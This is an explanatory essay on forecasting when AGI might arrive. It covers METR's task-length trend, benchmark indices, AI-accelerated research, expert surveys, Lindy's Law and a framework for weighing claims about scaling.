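Some forecasts compare computers with the brain. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. That much computation cost about $200,000, and the commenter expected it to cost about $30,000 five years later. Once many researchers can afford experiments on that scale, one of them may find a way to build AGI, with or without a language model. The commenter thought this reasoning alone could not justify more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years.

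This kind of forecast depends on somebody discovering a learning method roughly as efficient as the brain's, not on abilities emerging in larger language models. Having as much computation as the brain uses to learn is clearly not enough on its own, since GPT-3's training used about that much.

### The length of tasks

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It times skilled people on a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

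P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With h = 2 hours and k = 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work by itself.

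METR at first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. By early 2026 the pace was about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the updated figures. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. The date at which a forecaster expects a much longer horizon depends heavily on which pace continues:

| Horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
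|---|---|---|
| A month of work (167 hours) | March 2029 | June 2027 |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | April 2031 | July 2028 |

Nobody knows which row to use. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that it is unclear what horizon would allow an AI company to replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. Their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, had used METR's trend for this purpose, but they now prefer other measures.

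Measurement errors matter less than one might expect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the faster pace, that is only about four months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

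A tenfold increase in task length is harder for AI at some lengths than at others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Below 2 minutes and above 30, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, which makes it more reasonable to extend the trend.

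Time horizons are much shorter when measured on work inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecast by only about 18 months at the faster pace. But Naam found that the gap was growing, which suggests that the trend in real work is slower. Critics have raised the possibility that some of the companies' tasks were impossible, and no model could reach 80% if more than a fifth of them were.

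METR has started to test messier work. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

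Forecasting the length of programming tasks that AI will be able to complete next year therefore doesn't depend on a new ability emerging, but forecasting AGI from the same trend does, because it assumes that models will acquire judgment by the time they can do very long programming tasks.

### A general score and real jobs

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. At that rate, the best model would score about 202 in November 2028.

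This forecast is about benchmarks, and it needs no theory of emergence unless someone adds that a score of 202 amounts to AGI. The index doesn't define any score as AGI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the index's top two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### AI that speeds up AI research

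The most dramatic recent forecasts assume that AI will help produce the missing abilities. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

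The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that AI will probably surpass human AI researchers during 2027, meaning that a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods, which included extending recent trends in research ability and in how much AI speeds up staff, gave dates for superhuman AI researchers ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

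*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop through which AI could accelerate its own development. Better models do more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. If the first improvement takes ten months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, even an endless series of improvements would fit into 50 months, and progress would accelerate until something else limited it. If each improvement took 20% longer instead, progress would slow down. Davidson thinks the evidence favours much earlier automation of AI research, but is less sure that the loop will accelerate, because researchers may run short of computers for experiments.

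Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only AI research, so someone who thinks a shortage of real-world data will hold AI back elsewhere has no reason to change their mind. Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused so much of the speed-up, because a company whose researchers become more productive will normally also give them more computers for experiments. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. OpenAI asked its researchers how much computation or staff they would give up to keep the latest models, and Tadepalli calculates that their answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

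The objection about narrow evidence is the strongest. A forecaster who relies on faster AI research doesn't have to know which abilities will emerge with scale, but must assume that automated researchers can find whatever is missing without years of experience outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that assumption.

### Asking experts

Surveys combine forecasts that may rest on any of these arguments, or on none. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records.

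Those dates are much later than the AI Futures Project's, but the institute polled people in April and May, before most of the achievements described earlier. The question also sets a strict standard, since people staying ahead in just one occupation would delay the date. The answers assume that AI will meet that standard this century, so they don't reflect the doubts of anyone who thinks it won't.

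In the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, most members who answered doubted that neural networks alone would be enough for AGI. This result is about methods rather than dates, since someone could share that doubt and still expect AGI soon from a hybrid system. We can't tell from either survey whether the respondents were relying on emergence, so we can't use the objection to show that they were wrong to answer as they did.

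### Trends without a theory

The objection is right about any forecast that goes directly from "larger models gain new abilities" to a date for AGI. The broader claim that a forecast without a theory deserves little weight still needs support, and the history of other trends only partly supports it.

People could have extrapolated the growth of solar power without a deep theory. According to Random Chaos' *Why 'all exponentials become sigmoids' is a weak argument against AI scaling*, official forecasts of new solar installations were too low year after year. Someone who assumed that growth would continue would have done better than forecasters who expected it to level off.

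Processor clock speeds, by contrast, rose for decades and then stopped rising in the 2000s. *AI as Normal Technology* explains that manufacturers decided going faster was too expensive and mostly pointless. No one could have predicted this from the earlier speeds alone. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a forum post, makes a similar point about companies. If Tesla kept growing as it did in its fastest years, it would eventually take over the world economy. You have to understand the business to know why it won't, because the reason isn't in the growth chart.

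That is a good reason not to extend a trend indefinitely, but a much weaker reason to ignore it for the next year or two. The AI forecasts described above differ a good deal in how far they extend the trend. Starting from a two-hour horizon, reaching four hours takes one doubling, while reaching a working year takes about ten.

### Earlier as well as later

Not knowing where a threshold lies makes both early and late dates more likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs between 10⁵ and 10⁷ times as much computation as developers now use, and that computation grows tenfold every two years. AGI would then arrive in 10 to 14 years. Now suppose the forecaster widens the range to between 10 and 10¹¹ times, with each factor of ten equally likely. The middle of the range is still 12 years away, but there is now a 10% chance of AGI within four years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 20, both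 of which the forecaster had ruled out.

The range need not widen equally in both directions. AGI can't arrive earlier than today, but it might never arrive through scaling, so a forecaster who takes that possibility seriously should move the middle of the range later. But not knowing the thresholds is not itself a reason to doubt that scaling can work.

The AI Futures Project forecast AI's measured abilities too early and its effect on research too late. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the numerical predictions their scenario *AI 2027* had made for 2025 and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. But in August the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. On their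 reading of METR's report, the speedup that month was at least that large.

In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, Skalse makes a more general argument from past mistakes. People have often misjudged which problems are hard. Early researchers expected vision and movement to be easier for machines than planning and reasoning, and until recently most people would probably have expected self-driving cars before programs that write fiction. People have also misjudged which abilities depend on others, as the chess programs showed. GPT-3 could play decent chess but could not find its way through a small maze described in words.

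These mistakes are a reason for everyone to be less confident, including people who expect AGI to be far away. A forecaster in 2015 who assumed that AI must master driving before it could do advanced mathematics would have predicted much too late a date for the Riemann proof.

Skalse's other point does favour later dates. People tend to overestimate any program that uses language fluently, because in ordinary life only intelligent beings talk. They did this with ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot. This is a good reason to distrust impressions from conversation, but a much weaker reason to distrust results that don't depend on impressions, such as a proof that Lean has checked.

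### Waiting for a new idea

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that even if the sceptics are right and language models never become AGI, however large they get, the missing idea could come soon, and AGI with it. Transformers appeared nine years before the essay, and modern deep learning 16 years before it. If AGI needs another advance as big as transformers, Alexander expects to wait about nine more years, with a 25% chance of waiting three years or less. For an advance as big as deep learning, he expects to wait about 16 years, with a 25% chance of waiting five years or less.

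Alexander gets these numbers from Lindy's Law, the rule that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The formula behind it is

P(wait longer than t) = T/(T + t)

where T is the time since the last advance. It follows from assuming that we are at a random point in the gap between two advances. If the whole gap lasts L years, the share of it that has passed, T/L, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The remaining wait is longer than t only if L is greater than T + t, which means that T/L is less than T/(T + t). The probability of this is T/(T + t).

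The formula equals 1/2 when t = T, so it gives a median wait of 9 years for the next advance as big as transformers and 16 years for one as big as deep learning. It equals 3/4 when t = T/3, so it gives a 25% chance that the wait ends within 3 years for transformers and about 5.3 years for deep learning. It also supports some very late dates, since it gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next advance as big as transformers and implies an infinite average wait.

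Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* defends the rule as the default when we know nothing else about a process. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, you shouldn't expect to see it erupt during your visit. But there are several problems with using the rule for AI:

- We aren't at a random point. People ask when AGI will come largely because the last advance has just succeeded so spectacularly.
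- The answer depends on which advance we count from. Alexander's list also includes long reasoning in 2024 and the multi-layer perceptron, an early many-layered network, in 1967. Counting from 2024 gives a 25% chance within eight months, and counting from 1967 gives a 25% chance within about 20 years.
- The next big advance may not be the last one needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think an unknown number of steps remain.
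- We do know other things. For example, far more people now work on AI than in 2017, while the easiest discoveries may already be gone.

Alexander answers the point about easy discoveries by saying that growth in the number of researchers usually cancels it out, and that AI will soon add to the research effort. He also argues that a new idea could be put to full use faster than the transformer, which took five years to lead to ChatGPT, because developers spent most of that time scaling up and now have the computers. This is plausible for an idea that runs well on today's chips, but one that needs different hardware or long experience in the physical world could take much longer.

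He goes further and suggests that if language models stop improving, developers will try existing alternatives, and progress will resume from the same point at the same speed. That assumes one of the alternatives works, but when processor clock speeds stopped rising, no new idea restored the old trend.

The argument refutes the common reasoning that AGI must be far away because language models aren't enough. It doesn't establish a 25% chance of the right idea within three to five years, because that figure depends heavily on where we start counting.

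### How much depends on scaling

A forecaster who is unsure whether scaling is enough can combine both possibilities. Let q be the probability that scaling language models, with modest changes, is enough for AGI. Suppose that if it is, there is a 50% chance of AGI within five years. If it isn't, a new idea has to come first. Alexander's rule with T = 9 gives a 36% chance that one comes within five years, and we might guess that half of such ideas would lead to AGI in the same period, which makes 18%. Then

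P(AGI within five years) = 0.50q + 0.18(1 − q)

With q = 50%, the forecaster's total chance of AGI within five years is 25% + 9% = 34%. If a sceptic persuades them to lower q to 20%, the total falls to 10% + 14.4%, or about 24%. So the forecaster can lose most of their confidence in scaling and still put the chance at nearly one in four.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the 18%. If the chance without scaling were 5%, the same loss of confidence would roughly halve the total, from 27.5% to 14%. People who argue about whether scaling is enough may therefore really disagree about how quickly anyone could find and develop an alternative.

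### Questions to ask about a claim

When someone claims that scaling will or won't lead to AGI, these questions help to show how much the claim is worth:

- **What is being scaled?** A trend in pretraining is weak evidence about reinforcement learning or longer answers, and developers often change all of them at once.
- **Which ability is supposed to appear?** "New abilities will emerge" can hardly turn out false. "A model will design evaluations that METR's staff want to use" can.
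- **How will anyone measure it?** Many scores don't follow a simple curve as loss falls. The choice of tasks matters too, since the same model can have a horizon 33 times as long on METR's scale as in OpenAI's own work.
- **What did the forecaster predict beforehand?** The authors of *AI 2027* published numbers and then graded them, misses included. An explanation that someone produces after seeing a result deserves much less credit.
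- **What would count against the claim?** An advocate of scaling can name a limit on computation, as suggested earlier. Someone who says that scaling alone can't work should say which changes to the method would still count as scaling, and what a model built that way would have to do to prove them wrong.
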